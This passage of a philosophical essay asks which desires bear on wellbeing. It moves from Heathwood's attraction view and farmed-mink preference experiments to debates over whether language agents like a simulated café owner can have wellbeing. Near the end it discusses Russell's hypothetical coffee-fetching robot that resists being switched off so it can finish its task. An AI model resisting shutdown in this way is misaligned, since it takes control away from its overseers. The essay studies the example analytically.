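The arguments so far have assumed that frustrating a desire is bad for whoever has it. In "Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?" (2019), Chris Heathwood distinguishes two senses of wanting. In the behavioural sense, people want whatever they are disposed to bring about. In the other sense, they want something only if it attracts them, so that they find it appealing or look forward to it. Heathwood argues that only desires of attraction affect how well someone's life goes. Nora might go to her cousin's wedding only because her mother would be upset if she stayed away. She buys a train ticket, so she wants to go in the behavioural sense, but going doesn't attract her at all. If her train is cancelled and she misses the wedding, she has failed to do what she set out to do, but she may be no worse off.

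This is a problem for anyone who wants to infer interests from interpreted goals. Inverse planning and Dennett's intentional stance identify what an agent is disposed to bring about. They would identify Nora's desire to get to the wedding but miss Janet's craving for a mango, because she does nothing about it. A rat that presses a lever out of habit, and wouldn't eat the sugar if it came, has a goal in the behavioural sense at most.

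Changes in the brain can also make an animal pursue a reward more without enjoying it more. Susana Peciña, Kent Berridge and colleagues (2003) studied mice whose genes gave them unusually high levels of dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to one another. These mice ran to a sweet reward more readily than ordinary mice. But when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths, the mice didn't make more of the licking movements that mice make when they like a taste. An observer who saw only the running would have thought they enjoyed the sugar more.

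Being attracted to something doesn't require a concept of it. A baby can find a face delightful long before she can think of it as a face. So Heathwood's distinction excludes many attributed goals without excluding babies or dogs. But it seems to exclude anything that can't find things appealing, which may mean anything that can't feel.

### A good of one's own

Paul Taylor denies that every kind of interest depends on feeling. In *Respect for Nature* (1986), he calls each organism a "teleological centre of life" because its processes all tend to help it survive, grow and reproduce in its own way. He concludes that each organism has a good of its own, which things can promote or damage even if the organism takes no interest in them. For example, crushing a tree's roots harms the tree, and a gardener who wants to avoid this can find out what the tree needs.

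On this view, a goal is enough to give an agent a good, even if the agent doesn't represent it. The bird's as-if goal of leaving descendants would be part of its good, and so would a bacterium's swimming towards food. But Taylor excludes ordinary machines, because their purposes come from the people who made them. He leaves open whether future artificial intelligence could have a good that doesn't depend on its makers' purposes.

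Singer and many others think that only sentient beings, those that can feel pleasure or pain, have interests. Singer gives the example of a boy kicking a stone along the road. Nothing the boy does can matter to the stone, but a mouse would have an interest in not being kicked because it would suffer. The advocacy group Animal Ethics similarly argues that an animal has an interest in living because it can have experiences, whether or not it wants to stay alive.

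*Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) tells a story that separates the two views. A man leaves a vast fortune to his room heater, and the foundation that manages the money eventually makes the heater sentient. Before that, the trustees could have replaced a frayed cable or had the dust blown out, but this would have been good for the heater only in the way oil is good for an engine, by helping it do what people want from it. Once the heater can feel, the trustees have to ask what it would like, and it might hate being warm.

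Taylor's view is easier to accept for trees than for heaters, but a tree's good is probably not the kind of interest this dispute is about. People who replace a dying tree with a healthy sapling don't usually feel that they have made up for a wrong to the dying one. The word "interest" covers both needs and concerns, and an as-if goal gives an organism needs but not concerns.

### How hard a mink will push

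If what matters is how strongly an animal is attracted to something, an observer has to measure this without asking the animal. Georgia Mason and colleagues did so with sixteen farmed mink in "Frustrations of fur-farmed mink" (2001). Mink are semi-aquatic in the wild, but fur farms keep them in small wire cages without water to swim in. The researchers let each mink leave its cage to visit seven compartments. One was empty, and the others each held one of the following: a pool of water, a raised platform, a second nest, a tunnel, toys, or objects that the researchers kept changing. The mink had to push open a door to reach each compartment, and the researchers gradually made the doors heavier.

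An animal will push open a light door for something it only mildly likes, so the test of how much it values something is how its visits change as the door gets heavier. The empty compartment served as a baseline, because a mink might push any door just to look around. The mink valued the pool most by several measures, including the heaviest door they would open.

The researchers then shut the mink out of some compartments for a day and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in their urine. Losing the pool raised cortisol about as much as going without food did, while losing the empty compartment had no such effect. Measuring stress is useful because the dopamine experiment shows that an animal can work hard for something it doesn't especially enjoy. If an animal pushes heavy doors, comes back often and shows signs of stress when shut out, it is much more plausible that the outcome matters to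 it and that it isn't just carrying out a routine.

The researchers took the pool away from mink that had already swum in it. A mink that has never seen a pool may not miss it, so the study doesn't directly show that every caged mink suffers for lack of one. But a farmed mink may have no frustrated desire to swim and still be worse off for never having had the chance. This raises another form of the question about the woman who would have found new things to care about.

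The experiment doesn't show what the mink thought the pool was. They might have wanted to swim, dip their heads or look for prey. The researchers could have tested these possibilities with shallower water or a covered pool, but they didn't need to know the answer to conclude that farmed mink have an interest in something their cages don't provide. A goal attribution can be good evidence that an agent has a strong interest even if it is vague about what the agent wants.

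### Wellbeing from desires in AI systems

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in "AI Wellbeing" (2025) that some existing AI systems may have lives that can go well or badly. Their examples are language agents, which combine a language model with a stored record of memories, goals and plans. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2023) built 25 such agents and put them in a simulated town. They gave one, Isabella Rodriguez, the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party at her café. She invited other agents when she met them and got help with the decorations, and five of the twelve agents who had heard from her came.

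Isabella's goal is stored in plain English, and the program consults it when she decides what to do, so she meets the demand for representation better than the cow does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that if getting what you want is good for you, then the party was good for Isabella. They argue similarly about theories that list goods such as knowledge and achievement, and they deny that wellbeing requires consciousness.

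James Fanciullo (2025) replies that the leading versions of these theories don't have this result. Heathwood's, for example, requires that the agent find the prospect appealing. Isabella was disposed to bring the party about, but nothing in the record shows that the idea of it appealed to her. She might be described as excited in the text, but a language model could write that without any excitement. Andrew Lee argues more generally that only conscious beings can have wellbeing.

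Defenders of AI wellbeing can point out that many unfelt things seem bad for people, such as a betrayal they never discover. If harm need not be felt, they can ask why the victim must be able to feel anything. Someone whose only experience was an unchanging patch of white would be conscious, but it is hard to see why that experience should give them interests they would otherwise lack. This is a fair challenge to those who think any consciousness is enough for having interests, but a weaker one to Heathwood, who requires attraction, not just experience.

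Another problem is that such desires are easy to create and satisfy. A programmer could write "Isabella wants the kettle to be blue", have the program make it blue, and repeat this a million times overnight. If each satisfied desire made Isabella better off, the programmer would have done more good than most charities. One possible reply is that a line of text is a desire only if it guides what the agent does across many situations. That rules out the kettle example, but a programmer could meet the stricter requirement with a little more work. It seems more natural to conclude that achieving a system's aims isn't enough to benefit it.

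Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues (2024) gave several language models a test somewhat like the mink's doors. The models played a game in which they had to score as many points as possible, and were told that some of the high-scoring choices would cause them pain. Some models gave up points once the stated pain was severe enough. The researchers didn't take this as evidence that the models felt anything. Opening a door takes effort for a mink whatever anyone tells it, but the pain and the points in the game were only words in the instructions. The results show how a model weighs one described outcome against another, which helps predict its choices, but they don't show that either outcome matters to it.

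An agent can have plans that depend on its survival without wanting survival for its own sake. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that a robot told to fetch the coffee can't do so if it is dead. If the robot understands this, it may resist a person who reaches for its off switch. One could test whether this is why it resists by giving the job to another robot and telling the first that the coffee is on its way. If the first robot then lets itself be switched off, it was resisting so that the coffee would be fetched. If it still resists, an observer should look for another goal. Even if the robot is trying to survive, survival might not be good for it.

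### Purposes a life can have

People sometimes say that a life had a purpose that the person living it never knew. Purves and Delon (2017), in *Meaning in the lives of humans and other animals*, allow something close to this. On their theory, a life has meaning if the individual's intentional actions contribute to something valuable, whether or not the individual ever reflects on its value. A bird that raises its chicks can qualify, and so can Alexander Fleming, who wasn't trying to discover an antibiotic. An ape whose blood researchers use to make a serum does not qualify, because nothing the ape does contributes to the good results. The theory gives animals' lives meaning without making the valuable result one of their goals. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom defines the meaning of a person's life as a purpose that is large enough to encompass it, and that she has strong reason to embrace because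 of something beyond her everyday existence. Hammerton's (2024) review explains that such a life need not produce anything good, since loving and appreciating the good may be enough. A person could have reason to embrace a purpose that hasn't yet occurred to her, but an observer couldn't identify that purpose just from the results of her life.
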